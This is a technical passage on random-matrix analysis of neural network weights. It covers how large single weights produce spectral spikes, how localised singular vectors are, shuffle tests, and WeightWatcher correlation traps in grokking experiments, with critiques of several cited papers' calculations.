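The fourth moment (the average fourth power of the entries) matters because a single weight of size a adds a⁴/(mn) to the kurtosis of the entries, and the weight passes the threshold when this increase is more than 1. Kurtosis is therefore a quick check on whether the large weights are isolated. In one layer of Pythia-70m, Ding found an excess kurtosis of 197. The largest weights in that model are about 40σ to 50σ, and one such weight adds only 1 to 3 to the kurtosis of a layer with 2.4 million weights. That layer must therefore have at least dozens of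 very large weights, which could produce a spike together if many of them share a row or column.

### Estimating the bulk edge

All these thresholds depend on σ, and small errors in σ matter more than the randomness of the edge. Overestimating σ by 1% raises the estimated edge of the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix by 1.7σ, so a weight needs to be about 95σ before its spike is above the estimated edge. With a 5% overestimate, the spikes from weights of up to 113σ fall below the estimated edge.

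The median absolute weight gives a good estimate of σ when most of the matrix is noise. Learned patterns spread over the whole matrix make the estimate too high because they add to every weight. For example, 100 such patterns of strength 200σ increase the standard deviation of the entries by 4.3% and raise the estimated edge from 168.9σ to 176.3σ. The singular value produced by a single weight of up to about 111σ then falls below the estimated edge.

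The median singular value is less sensitive to such patterns. In pure noise, the edge is 2.48 times the median for a square matrix and 1.72 times for a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix. Multiplying the median by this ratio overestimates the edge by only 1.3% in the example with 100 learned patterns. The analyst can reduce the error further by removing the singular values above the first estimate, taking the median of the rest and repeating the calculation. If the two methods disagree by more than a few percent, the bulk probably isn't independent noise, and the analyst should be cautious about weights near the threshold.

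Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared two methods that use more of the spectrum. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) chooses the σ for which the middle part of the spectrum best matches the Marchenko-Pastur law. Gaussian broadening smooths the spectrum, then fits the law's density to it. Their threshold also includes an allowance for the random variation of the edge, which with their settings would raise the edge of the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix by only 0.07σ.

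They tested the methods on three image classifiers. For most layers, the methods gave similar counts of singular values above the edge, such as 54 and 50 in one layer of AlexNet. The largest difference was in the first layer of a simple network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, where BEMA gave 226 and Gaussian broadening gave 260. The choice of method can therefore change whether dozens of singular values near the edge are counted as above it, and these would include the spike from a weight that had only just passed its threshold.

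### An edge estimate that counts noise as signal

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* shows how much the estimate of the noise variance can matter. Dewage and colleagues divide the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. The usual Marchenko-Pastur edge for squared singular values would then be this estimate times (1 + √γ)².

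If the paper used that edge, its cutoff for a square matrix would be twice the median squared singular value, or 1.41 times the median singular value. The correct cutoff is 2.48 times the median singular value. The noise variance estimate would be too low by a factor of three, and 31% of the singular values of a pure-noise matrix would count as outliers. For an attention matrix of Llama-2-7B, that would be about 1,290 of the 4,096 singular values. The paper reports averages of 1,392 to 1,519 outliers for the four types of attention matrix in that model. In all the square matrices it covers, across 11 models, between 33% and 39% of the singular values count as outliers.

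The reported shares of energy (the sum of squared singular values) have the same problem. Outliers hold between 79% and 94% of the energy in the square matrices, but the same cutoff would attribute 72% of the energy in pure noise to outliers. Every count is above the noise level, so these matrices contain more than noise, but the counts aren't enough to determine how many spikes are real. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their variance formula is approximate but describe the difference as slight.

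The error also affects a comparison between model designs. The paper reports that value matrices have far fewer spectral outliers when several query heads share one value head, with the average falling from 1,392 in Llama-2-7B to 219 in Llama-3-8B. But the value matrix in Llama-3-8B is 1,024 by 4,096, and in a pure-noise matrix of that shape, the cutoff would mark only about 13% of the singular values, or 136, as outliers. Noise alone would produce a drop from about 1,290 to 136, so most of the reported difference probably comes from the shape of the matrix.

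The table of single weights above 4σ in the same paper has a different problem. Its totals match the spectral counts multiplied by the number of layers:

| Matrix | Spectral outliers per layer | Times 32 layers | Reported total of weights above 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, query | 1,518.7 | 48,598 | 48,599 |
| Llama-2-7B, value | 1,392.3 | 44,554 | 44,553 |
| Llama-3-8B, value | 219.1 | 7,011 | 7,012 |

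The paper's removal experiments confirm the match. In Llama-2-7B, Dewage and colleagues removed 186,273 singular values below the cut, the same number they had found above it. The four totals for "entries" in that model add up to 186,277. In Llama-3-8B, the team zeroed 883,337 query weights above 4σ, whereas the table gives 49,133. The table almost certainly repeats the spectral counts, so 883,337 is the number to use for weights.

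The difference changes which matrices seem to have the most large weights. According to the table, the key matrices of Llama-3-8B hold 9.5% of the model's large attention weights, compared with 42.8% for the query matrices. But the key matrices are a quarter of the size of the query matrices. In the removal experiments, 234,239 key weights are large, which is 0.17% of the total, compared with 0.16% of query weights, so large weights are about equally common in both.

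### Matching a spike to a large weight

A weight that passes the threshold may still be hard to find in the spectrum, because learned patterns can produce larger singular values. Nishikawa and colleagues found between 10 and 260 singular values above the edge in each layer of their classifiers. In a down-projection with 50 learned spikes above 180σ, a weight of 100σ would produce at best the 51st largest singular value, so a plot of the top ten would not show it.

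The formula can be run backwards to check each spike. Nishikawa and colleagues use this version to estimate the strength of the pattern behind an observed singular value s:

a² = ½ [ s² − m − n + √((s² − m − n)² − 4mn) ].

For s = 237.1 in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, this gives a = 200. If the largest weight in the matrix is only 8σ, no single weight can cause the spike. A single row could cause it if its length were about 226σ, and a single column could if its length were about 210σ. If no row or column is that long, the spike must come from a pattern that covers several rows and several columns.

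If the matrix does have a weight of about 200σ, that weight is a strong candidate for the cause of the spike. The analyst can set it to zero and recompute the singular values. If the spike disappears and the other large singular values barely change, the weight produced the spike. The match between weight and spike is less clear when a learned pattern has nearly the same strength or uses the same row or column, because the SVD can then mix the two. The singular vectors are then better evidence than the singular value, because they concentrate on one row and one column when a single weight dominates.

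## Telling from the singular vectors which kind of outlier it is

A singular value of 222σ in a 4,096 by 11,008 down-projection could come from one weight of 182σ, a single oversized row, a single oversized column, or a pattern spread over the whole matrix. The singular vectors differ in each case.

| Structure behind the spike | Left singular vector (stream coordinates) | Right singular vector (hidden units) |
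|---|---|---|
| Single weight of 182σ | localised, 85% of its squared length on one coordinate | localised, 72% on one unit |
| Rogue row, with weights twice the usual size | localised, 85% on one coordinate | spread out |
| Rogue column, with weights three times the usual size | spread out | localised, 72% on one unit |
| Distributed pattern of strength 182σ | spread out | spread out |

The largest entry of a localised left vector gives the row to inspect, and the largest entry of a localised right vector gives the column. These signatures hold only in the model's original axes. A random rotation of the residual stream spreads out the left vectors of W_down, so a single large weight looks like a rogue column, and a rogue row looks like a distributed pattern.

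For a rogue row, the right singular vector points in almost the same direction as the row. In the example above, 96% of the vector's squared length lies along that direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a similar result for matrices of activations, in which each row is a token. If one token's vector is much longer than the rest, the top singular value is close to that vector's length, and the top right singular vector is close to its direction.

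When a few large weights share a row or column, one singular vector is concentrated on a single coordinate and the other on a few. In Phi-3-mini, three super weights share hidden unit 808. If they produced a spike, its right vector would be concentrated on that unit and its left vector on three stream coordinates. In Llama-13B, two super weights share a row, so if they produced a spike, its left vector would have one main coordinate and its right vector two.

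We would expect learning to produce distributed patterns. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that if an attention head must respond to one pair of features, and the model's features point evenly in all directions, the top singular vectors of the head's weights align exactly with that pair. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) describes a pattern that covers nearly a whole layer. In the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, more than 99.9% of hidden units stay off by default, mainly because their input weights oppose one direction that all inputs share. If this common component were strong enough to produce a spike, the singular vector on the hidden-unit side would be spread over almost every unit.

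### Measuring localisation

The participation ratio of a unit vector v with N entries is

PR = 1 / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_N⁴).

The participation ratio is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and k if k entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero. The entries of a random unit vector are close to Gaussian with variance 1/N, so their average fourth power is 3/N² and the participation ratio is about N/3. For the down-projection above, this gives about 1,365 for a random left vector and 3,669 for a random right vector. The ratio varies by only 2% to 3% around these values, so a left vector with a ratio of 1,200 is unusual.

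Other papers use similar names for different quantities. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of fourth powers itself, so larger values mean more localisation. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), "participation ratio" means the squared sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the sum of their squares. This quantity does not depend on the choice of axes, so it does not measure localisation.

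Mao and colleagues use entropy instead. They treat the squared entries p_i of a unit vector as probabilities and compute log N + Σ p_i log p_i. This is log N for a vector with one nonzero entry and 0 for a vector whose entries all have the same magnitude. A random vector scores about 0.73.

The Porter-Thomas comparison uses the whole distribution of a singular vector's entries. The null hypothesis is that the entries are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N. Thamm and colleagues check this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one. A small p-value is evidence that the vector isn't noise, but it doesn't show whether the vector is localised.

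The Porter-Thomas test can also miss a single large entry. Suppose one of 4,096 entries holds 9% of the squared length and the rest are noise. That entry is 19 times the typical size, and the participation ratio falls from 1,365 to about 120. But the cumulative distribution shifts by only about 0.011, and rejecting noise at the 5% level takes a gap of about 0.021. A learned vector whose entries mostly have the same sign can fail the test even though its participation ratio is near or above N/3. The test, the participation ratio and the largest entry are therefore all worth computing.

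In a trained matrix, the p-values of noise vectors average more than the usual 0.5. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) traces this to learned singular vectors whose entries have a nonzero mean. Noise vectors must be perpendicular to these learned vectors, which pushes the means of the noise vectors towards zero and makes them fit the Gaussian curve too well. Random vectors with a mean of exactly zero had an average p-value of 0.74, and adding a low-rank matrix to pure noise gave 0.71. An average of 0.7 in the bulk therefore doesn't mean the test is faulty.

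### How much of the vector lies on the weight's coordinate

Even a single large weight doesn't produce perfectly localised singular vectors, because the noise in its row and column spreads part of each vector's length over other coordinates. The share that stays at the weight's own coordinate follows from the spike formula for a weight a in an m by n matrix, again in units of σ. Let x be the left vector's entry at the weight's row, and y the right vector's entry at its column.

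Raising the weight by a small amount raises its singular value by xy times that amount. The spike formula can be written as s² = a² + m + n + mn/a², and its derivative gives

xy = (a⁴ − mn) / (a³s).

The feedback equations from the previous section also fix the ratio of the two entries, y/x = √((a² + m)/(a² + n)). Combining the two results gives the shares of squared length:

x² = (a⁴ − mn) / (a²(a² + m)) on the left,

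y² = (a⁴ − mn) / (a²(a² + n)) on the right.

Both are zero at the threshold and approach 1 as the weight grows. The same formulas give the left share for a rogue row of length L, with a² = L² − n, and the right share for a rogue column of length L, with a² = L² − m.

The spike's rank-one piece has the entry sxy at the weight's position. This entry is a fraction 1 − mn/a⁴ of the weight a.

| Weight | Singular value | Left share | Left PR | Right share | Right PR | Fraction of the weight in the piece |
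|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 169.0 | 9% | 120 | 5% | 320 | 14% |
| 100 | 172.1 | 39% | 6.6 | 26% | 15 | 55% |
| 150 | 199.0 | 77% | 1.7 | 61% | 2.7 | 91% |
| 200 | 237.1 | 88% | 1.3 | 76% | 1.7 | 97% |

A weight just past the threshold of 82σ therefore has singular vectors that are mostly spread out. At 85σ, the weight's own coordinate holds only 9% of the left vector's squared length, so checking only whether one coordinate holds most of the vector would misidentify the outlier as a distributed pattern. But the participation ratio is still far below the noise value, and 9% is much too large to be chance, since the largest entry of a noise vector of this length typically holds about 0.3%.

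The right share is smaller because noise can spread the right vector over more coordinates. In a matrix with more rows than columns, the left share would be smaller.

Biroli and colleagues worked out the case of a symmetric matrix, where the same large value appears at two mirrored positions. If that value is S times the threshold, each of the two corresponding coordinates holds ½(1 − 1/S²) of the top eigenvector's squared length. In their simulations of matrices with 1,000 and 2,000 rows, the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvector's coordinates followed this prediction.

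The singular value and the left share can be checked against each other. If a single weight produced a singular value of 237σ, that weight should be 200σ and the left share should be 88%. If the observed share is only 44%, a single weight does not fully explain the spike. The structure may cover several coordinates, or the SVD may have mixed it with another structure.

### Mixing between near-equal singular values

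When two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't determine their vectors individually. *Activation Flow* (2026), a paper on steering language models, gives the example of a matrix with singular values 3, 2, 2 and 1. The vectors for 3 and 1 are fixed up to sign. For the two 2s, only the plane their vectors span is fixed. Any pair of perpendicular unit vectors in that plane will do, provided the same rotation is applied on the left and right.

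Suppose that a down-projection contains a weight of 200σ and a learned, spread-out pattern of the same strength. Both produce singular values near 237σ. If the SVD returns vectors halfway between the two, each left vector has about 44% of its squared length on the weight's row, so both structures look half localised. A lone weight with that share would be about 104σ and would produce a singular value of only 173σ, so the observed 237σ shows that the vectors are mixed.

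The singular values needn't be exactly equal. Restricting the matrix to the two structures' directions leaves a 2 by 2 matrix, with the strengths p and q on the diagonal and small couplings e and f off it. The SVD turns the original directions by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ ≈ (e + f) / (p − q).

A spread-out pattern of strength 200σ has a small component on the weight's own row and column, so e + f is typically around 4σ. About 1% of the squared length moves from one vector to the other if the strengths differ by 20σ, 15% if they differ by 4σ, and 38% if they differ by 1σ. The singular vectors of two spikes can therefore be noticeably mixed when the spikes' strengths are within about 2% of each other.

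A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin proved in 1972 gives a general limit on how far singular vectors can turn. Let E be a change to the matrix W, and ‖E‖ its largest singular value. Let δ be the distance from the singular value of interest in W + E to the other singular values of W (counting zero as one of them if the matrix is not square). If the left vector turns by an angle α and the right vector by β, then

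sin²α + sin²β ≤ 2‖E‖² / δ².

A change of strength 2σ with a gap of 20σ can move at most 2% of the squared length, summed over the left and right singular vectors. With a gap of 2σ the bound is 200%, which excludes nothing because each vector has a squared length of 1. The bound covers the worst case, so it can be very loose. If E is the entire noise matrix, with a strength of 169σ, the bound gives no guarantee for a weight of 200σ, although the formula above puts 88% of the left vector's squared length on the correct coordinate.

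The remedy is to examine the subspace spanned by the singular vectors whose singular values are close together. This means adding up u_k[i]² over the left vectors in the group for each stream coordinate i, and doing the same with the right vectors for each hidden unit. These sums stay the same however the SVD mixes the vectors within the group. In the example, the sum over the two left vectors is 88% for the weight's row, compared with 0.05% for a typical coordinate in a random pair of vectors.

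Adding up the group's rank-one pieces s_k u_k v_kᵀ gives an even more direct test. The sum has an entry of about 194σ at the position of the 200σ weight, and its other entries are at most a few σ. Removing that entry and decomposing the rest would show the learned pattern by itself.

The group should extend until the next singular value is many σ away. Wedin's theorem applies to a group of r vectors with 2r in place of 2, and δ then measures the distance only to singular values outside the group. Grouping doesn't work at the bulk edge, where the top singular values of noise are only about 0.3σ apart. A weight of 85σ produces a singular value only about 0.1σ above the edge, so its vector is likely to mix with noise vectors. The share in a particular matrix may therefore differ a lot from 9%.

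### Singular vectors in trained networks

Thamm and colleagues applied the Porter-Thomas test and the inverse participation ratio to image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and also analysed the pretrained AlexNet and VGG19. In the fully connected layers, most singular vectors were indistinguishable from noise, but those with the largest singular values had low p-values and were more localised than random vectors. In a convolutional layer, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated from noise, but the matrix had rank only 300, which made the test less reliable.

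They interpret localisation as a sign of learned information, but a large weight that arose by chance would localise the vectors too, so the interpretation has to be checked against the weights themselves. Their design also can't separate the four signatures. They tested only the vectors on the shorter side of each matrix, so a single weight would look the same as a rogue row or column. They also averaged the results over 15 neighbouring singular values, which would blur one strongly localised vector into its neighbours.

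A layer can learn something even when its singular vectors look like noise. Thamm and colleagues rescaled the output of one network so that its weights hardly changed during training. The p-values stayed around 0.5 across the whole spectrum of a hidden layer, but the network still classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. When they reset that layer's weights to their initial values, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that the test didn't detect.

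To measure how well a right singular vector v_k lines up with a layer's inputs, Staats and colleagues took its largest overlap with any principal direction f_j of those inputs,

O_k = max over j of (v_k · f_j),

where the f_j are the eigenvectors of the inputs' covariance matrix. They used text from Wikipedia and from books, and the models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the overlap was above 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The overlap was much lower inside the noise bulk. The query, key and value matrices in block 10 of Pythia and Llama also had high overlaps at their largest singular values. The down-projections had clear overlaps at both ends of the spectrum in Pythia but hardly any in Llama.

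They also followed Pythia's block 10 through training. After 1,000 steps, the top singular vectors of every matrix type already overlapped with the inputs' main directions. Those of the attention-output matrix later lost this overlap. In the down-projection, the singular vectors with the smallest singular values began to overlap with these directions only late in training.

These results connect spikes with the data a layer receives, but a vector with a high overlap can still be localised. If one stream coordinate varies far more than the others, the first principal direction of the inputs lies almost entirely on that coordinate. A rogue column that multiplies this coordinate would then produce a localised right singular vector with an overlap near 1. Computing the participation ratios of v_k and f_j as well would show whether these vectors are localised. The study covers blocks 5, 10 and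 15, whereas most published super weights are in layers 1 to 4.

### Evidence at known super weights

No one seems to have published a measurement of how localised a down-projection's singular vectors are at a known super weight. The closest experiment is by Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*. They rebuilt the layer 1 down-projection of Llama-2-7B from only its largest singular values, and had to keep at least 1,500 of the 4,096 to recover the super weight at row 2533 and column 7890.

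A weight well past the threshold should be recovered with far fewer singular values. By the formula above, a single rank-one piece reproduces 97% of a weight of 200σ. The slow recovery therefore suggests that this super weight has no spike of its own, unless the criterion for recovery was extremely strict. Zagitov and colleagues repeated the experiment in layer 17, which has no known super weight, and again needed nearly all the singular values to recover the weights that matter most for the layer's output. Slow recovery is therefore common among important weights in general.

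The super weight in Llama-2-7B also meets Ren and colleagues' rule, so it is at least 1,000 times the median of its column. In an ordinary column this would make it about 670σ, and one piece would reproduce more than 99.9% of it. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the rest of the column is unusually small. The threshold is then higher than 82σ, because the weight has to supply nearly all of the 104σ a column needs to produce a spike.

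Other studies found localised directions in the whole MLP or the whole layer. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, the leading left singular vector of a linear approximation to the same layer of Llama-2-7B is 6.05 degrees from the average direction of the oversized token vectors. A few coordinates account for most of the length of those vectors, so this singular vector must be localised. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) wrote each output coordinate of the MLP as a quadratic function of its input. For the coordinates with massive activations, the matrix of this function had one eigenvalue orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and the corresponding eigenvector was nearly the same for all these coordinates.

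In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found that a large value at input coordinate 894 acts almost entirely through hidden unit 1417, which accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients. The MLP's output points within about a third of a degree of column 1417 of W_down, which is concentrated on a few residual stream coordinates. If this column produced a large outlying singular value, the right singular vector would be concentrated on unit 1417 and the left singular vector on those coordinates.

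None of these results establishes that W_down itself has a spike. A hidden unit can dominate the whole MLP because its input weights are large, even if its column in W_down is too short to pass the threshold. For the super weight in Llama-2-7B, the missing measurement requires only one SVD of W_down and a list of u_k[2533]² and v_k[7890]² for every k. If the weight has its own spike, a large share of each total will fall on the same k, or on the same small group of k if the spike is mixed with others. If it has none, both totals will be spread over hundreds or thousands of singular vectors.

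## Shuffling the entries and rotating the matrix as tests

So far, the comparison for a trained matrix has been Gaussian noise of the same shape. An analyst can also build a comparison from the matrix itself, either by shuffling its entries, which preserves the values of the individual weights, or by rotating it, which preserves the singular values.

Shuffling moves every entry of W to a random position. This keeps the values, including the largest, but destroys any arrangement into rows, columns or other patterns. Random rotation replaces W with PWQᵀ, where P and Q are random rotations. This keeps the singular values, but makes the singular vectors point in random directions and the entries look Gaussian.

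The table gives the largest entry and the largest singular value for four structures in a 4,096 by 11,008 noise matrix, in units of σ. The bulk edge is at 168.9.

| Structure | Original matrix | After shuffling | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 200σ | entry 200, singular value 237.1 | entry 200, singular value 237.1 | entry 6, singular value 237.1 |
| Rogue row, with weights twice the usual size | entry 8, singular value 222.5 | entry 8, bulk edge | entry 6, singular value 222.5 |
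| Distributed pattern of strength 200σ, with mixed signs | entry 6, singular value 237.1 | entry 6, bulk edge | entry 6, singular value 237.1 |
| One weight of 50σ | entry 50, bulk edge | entry 50, bulk edge | entry 6, bulk edge |

Shuffling the entries shows whether a spike comes from their values, in which case it survives, or from their arrangement, in which case it disappears. Rotating the matrix keeps every spike but removes large entries, long rows and localised singular vectors, so it shows which measurements depend on the axes. In the example of the 200σ weight, rotation lowers the kurtosis of the entries from about 38 to 3.

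Rotated copies are also a fairer comparison than Gaussian noise for measurements such as row lengths. The spikes that a trained matrix has learned make its rows vary in length, even when the spikes have nothing to do with single coordinates. The rotated copies have the same spikes, so if the longest row of W is far longer than the longest row in each of 20 rotated copies, the spikes alone can't explain the difference.

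### Shuffling within rows or columns

A full shuffle removes the spikes caused by rogue rows, rogue columns and distributed patterns alike. To tell them apart, an analyst can shuffle the entries within each row, which keeps the row's norm but breaks up the columns, or do the same within each column. The analyst can also flip the sign of each entry at random, which keeps all the magnitudes but destroys any pattern in the signs. The next table gives the largest singular value after each change.

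| Structure | Full shuffle | Within rows | Within columns | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 200σ | 237.1 | 237.1 | 237.1 | 237.1 |
| Rogue row, weights twice the usual size | bulk edge | 222.5 | bulk edge | 222.5 |
| Rogue column, weights three times the usual size | bulk edge | bulk edge | 221.9 | 221.9 |
| Distributed pattern of 200σ, mixed signs | bulk edge | bulk edge | bulk edge | bulk edge |
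| Distributed pattern of 200σ, all weights positive | 237.1 | 237.1 | 237.1 | bulk edge |

Shuffling within rows or within columns is a useful test for the bands of large entries that *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* maps. If the row bands in a query matrix produce a spike only because their weights are large, the spike should survive a shuffle within rows and disappear after a shuffle within columns. The opposite should hold for the column bands in the output matrices.

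A learned pattern can also survive a shuffle within rows if its weights have the same sign throughout each row, because shuffling doesn't change the row's mean. Subtracting each row's mean before shuffling prevents this. The same applies to columns.

### How WeightWatcher counts correlation traps

A correlation trap is a spectral spike that appears after a full shuffle. WeightWatcher looks for traps in each layer as follows.

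1. Take the weight matrix W of a saved model.
2. Shuffle all its entries.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix and convert them to eigenvalues.
4. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to these eigenvalues, which gives an estimate of σ and of the bulk edge.
5. Count the eigenvalues that exceed the edge by more than its expected random variation.

Shuffling makes a large weight easier to find when the matrix also has many learned patterns. In the earlier down-projection example, 50 learned spikes hid the spike produced by a weight of 100σ. If those 50 spikes come from mixed-sign patterns of strength 200σ, shuffling turns the patterns into ordinary noise, which raises the bulk edge to about 172.6σ. The weight then produces the largest singular value, at about 175.2σ.

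*SETOL* describes traps as the result of one or a few spuriously large entries, or of a rank-one perturbation of the matrix. The second part is too broad, because a rank-one perturbation can also be a distributed pattern of mixed signs, which shuffling destroys. A rank-one perturbation leaves a trap only if it contains large enough single entries or shifts the mean of all the entries.

In theory, a network should store what it learns in the arrangement of its weights, so a spike that doesn't depend on the arrangement is suspect. Such a spike may also distort the shape of the original spectrum. In an example from *SETOL*, a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits had its lowest test error at 16 times the default learning rate, and its shuffled first layer had no trap. At 32 times the default, a trap appeared and both training and test error rose sharply. *SETOL* adds that the origin of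 traps is not fully understood and that not every trap goes with poor performance on new data.

### Large weights that leave no trap

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, prove that a single weight whose absolute value exceeds the bulk edge leaves a trap, meaning a singular value above the bulk edge after the entries are shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change the weight's absolute value, the length of the column containing it is at least that value, and the largest singular value is at least the length of any column.

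This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix it requires a weight of 169σ, but a weight produces a spike once it exceeds σ times the fourth root of mn, or 82σ. Prakash and Martin mistakenly equate their condition with the exact point at which a spike separates from the bulk.

A layer with a trap count of zero can still have entrywise outliers, because weights between about 6σ and 82σ produce no trap in this matrix. Finding super weights still requires checking the list of entries and the activation spikes.

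Several moderately large weights can produce a trap together, but only if the shuffle puts them in the same row or column. Among 20 large weights in a 200 by 200 matrix, about two pairs will share a row or column after each shuffle. The threshold for that matrix is 14.1σ, so two weights of 12σ in one row, with a combined strength of 17σ, would form a trap. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, any of 20 large weights would share a row or column in only about one shuffle in 16. Repeating the shuffle distinguishes these chance combinations, which produce a trap only some of the time, from a single weight above the threshold, which produces one every time.

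### A false alarm from a nonzero mean

The bottom row of the previous table shows that a pattern whose weights are all positive keeps its large singular value under every kind of shuffling. A single large weight does the same, so shuffling can't distinguish the two, even though none of the pattern's entries is large.

Suppose that the entries of a noise matrix have a mean μ instead of zero. The mean adds the same number to every entry, which is a rank-one pattern of strength μ√(mn). It produces a spike once this strength is above the fourth root of mn, so the critical mean is

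μ = σ / (mn)^(1/4).

For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the critical mean is only 0.0122σ, a shift too small to notice in a histogram of the weights. A mean of 0.02σ puts the largest singular value at 188.8σ, and a mean of 0.03σ puts it at 238.3σ, slightly above the spike from a weight of 200σ. The critical mean shrinks as matrices grow, so a false alarm from a nonzero mean is more likely in large models.

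The remedy is to subtract the mean from every entry before shuffling. The mean is easy to measure, because the average of 45 million independent weights has a standard error of 0.00015σ. *SETOL* notes that the mean may drift harmlessly during training, since nothing controls it directly, and suggests recentring.

The singular vectors of the shuffled matrix are a second check. When the matrix has a single weight of 200σ, the left singular vector has a participation ratio of 1.3. When the entries instead have a mean of 0.02σ, the ratio is about 2,030. This is higher than the 1,365 of a noise vector because the vector's entries mostly have the same sign and similar sizes. A trap with spread-out singular vectors and no large entry in the matrix almost certainly comes from the mean.

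### Traps in networks trained for a very long time

The main experiments on traps concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later starts to do well on new data. In May 2026 Prakash and Martin published *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, in which they continued training long after that point. Test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed close to perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking.

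They used three networks. The first was a three-layer classifier with 200 units in each hidden layer, trained for 10 million steps on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The second was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The third was an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learned facts about 2,000 invented entities and had to combine pairs of those facts to answer new questions.

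The table gives the trap counts for the first two. The MNIST counts are averages at the end of each phase.

| Network and layer | Before grokking | At good test accuracy | After test accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| MNIST, second layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST, first layer, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST, second layer, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
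| Modular addition, average of eight matrices | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The average test accuracy of the modular-addition network was 40% before grokking, 97% during it and 68% afterwards. In the GPT-2 style model, traps appeared around the time the test loss reached its minimum. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), an earlier account of the MNIST experiment, lists one trap in each layer at peak test accuracy without weight decay, whereas the 2026 papers list none. It is therefore safer to describe the middle column as "near zero" than as "zero".

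There were no traps before grokking, when test accuracy was also low, so poor test accuracy alone doesn't produce them. Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of test accuracy. This is consistent with traps lowering test accuracy, but weight decay could also limit large weights and overfitting separately.

Prakash and Martin also checked whether traps merely reflect the overall size of the weights. In a version of the MNIST experiment with rescaled weights, their total size changed between phases, but traps again appeared only in the last phase. This is expected because multiplying a whole matrix by a constant scales the fitted bulk edge by the same factor. Repeating the shuffle changed the trap counts slightly but not the difference between phases.

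The traps in the MNIST network probably come from large weights. After test accuracy fell, the most extreme weight in the 200 by 784 first layer was −14.78. If the ordinary weights still had their initial spread of about 0.165, this weight had a magnitude of about 90σ, far above the 20σ threshold for a matrix of that shape.

Prakash and Martin instead interpret traps as a large shift in the mean of the weights. But one weight of −14.78 among 156,800 moves the mean by only 0.0001. The shift would have to be almost 90 times larger to produce a trap by itself, so it doesn't explain the trap unless most of the other weights shifted too.

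In Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests by Prakash and Martin, the gap between that network's shuffled spectrum and the fitted Marchenko-Pastur law also grew, from 0.02 at peak test accuracy to 0.30 at the end, when the layer had nine traps. Nine of 200 eigenvalues can account for a gap of only about 0.045, so the rest of the spectrum had stopped following the law too. Heavy tails in the weights as a whole could cause this, and they would make the fitted edge, and therefore the exact number of traps, unreliable.

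### Separating harmful traps from benign ones

A super weight above the threshold would produce a trap even in a model that works well, so a trap alone is not evidence of overfitting.

Prakash and Martin accept that some traps are benign and propose a test that needs no training or test data. They map a trap back to the original positions of its weights, replace it with a random vector, and run the original and altered models on random inputs (random tokens for the language models, Gaussian noise for the MNIST network). The score is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical. When they compared the scores with the change in test error, traps with scores near zero had little effect, and higher scores went with larger changes. The scale differs between models, so the score can rank traps only within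 one model.

Prakash and Martin call a trap benign if replacing it hardly changes test accuracy, and harmful if accuracy changes in either direction. A super weight that the model depends on would therefore count as a harmful trap. In their experiments, most replacements either lowered test accuracy or had very little effect. The score can identify traps that affect the output, but finding out whether a model would be better without one requires real test data.

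One of their interventions is better evidence of harm. After its test accuracy fell, the MNIST network classified almost all Gaussian noise as a 5 when the noise matched the brightness and contrast of the digit images. When they replaced one trap in the first layer with a random vector, the network's bias towards 5 became much weaker. A removed trap usually came back when training continued. However, whether a trap was localised gave little indication of whether it was harmful.

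They also counted the traps in each layer of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI has published. They found many in both, and suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways. They warn that the counts are only a screening result and don't establish harmful behaviour, and that nobody should use them alone as a general score for quality or safety.

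The warning is right, and two further reasons support it. A count of traps doesn't show whether each one comes from a large weight or a nonzero mean, and useful large weights are best documented in large language models. For each trap in these models, the next steps would be to recentre the matrix, repeat the shuffle and look for a large weight where the singular vectors concentrate.

### Heavy-tailed spectra and ordinary entries

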